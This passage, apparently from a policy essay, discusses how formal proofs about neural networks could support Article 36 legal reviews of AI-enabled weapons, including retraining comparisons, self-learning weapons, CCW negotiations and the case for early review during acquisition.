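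Retraining can alter every weight in a network and leave its behaviour almost the same, or alter the weights slightly and change an important answer. A verifier could help to tell these cases apart. Developers could run it again on the properties they proved for the old network. They could also ask it to compare the two networks directly:

x ∈ X ⇒ new network(x) = old network(x)

where the outputs are the labels. VNN-LIB 2.0, which allows properties of several networks at once, is suited to such comparisons. A proof would be a strong reason not to repeat the review for inputs in X, and a counterexample would show the reviewer an input on which the label had changed. For networks that take camera images, X would have to be small, so most of the comparison would still depend on tests.

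A weapon that keeps learning after activation has no fixed network to verify. The ICRC considers that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature because its user can't foresee its effects. A proof about separate release code would remain valid, but it wouldn't resolve this objection, because the code doesn't determine what the weapon attacks within its limits.

The UN draft also tells states to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, by means that include testing and evaluation. When the group met in March 2026, a few participants objected that the draft presented reviews, testing and training as recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out at the same meeting that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the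 group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Are tests and expert judgement enough?

Nobody seems to have proposed using network proofs in these reviews, so nobody has published an objection, but current practice suggests one. Article 36 requires a legal assessment of a weapon's normal or expected use, which realistic tests examine. The law doesn't demand certainty. States accept missiles that sometimes miss, and the ICRC itself writes of a user who is "reasonably satisfied" that an attack won't be indiscriminate. Specialists can explain the test results to the lawyers. A proof would add certainty mostly where the legal question is easy, and might make a reviewer too confident about the rest.

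This reply is largely right about distinction and proportionality, because no proof is available for the questions that matter there. It is weaker for things a weapon must never do. Even if every flight so far has stayed inside a boundary, the software may not always keep the weapon there, and proving that it will takes little effort if the code is simple. Expert judgement is also less reliable for neural networks than for conventional weapons. Buchan writes that even close consultation with technical experts may not establish that an AI-enabled weapon can comply with the law, and that the reviewer may then have to restrict or prohibit the weapon.

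Proofs could also help states that buy weapons abroad. A buyer has to conduct its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another state's approval. Repeating the tests is expensive, but the buyer can check a recorded proof with a small program if the contract gives it the software and the network's weights.

*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), an Australian case study, reports that Article 36 reviews typically come late in acquisition and recommends starting them during early design. A lawyer involved that early can ask for a geographic limit as a written requirement, and engineers can keep the code that enforces it separate from the network. If the review begins only when the weapon is finished, the limit may be part of the network's learned behaviour, which makes it much harder to prove that the weapon obeys it.
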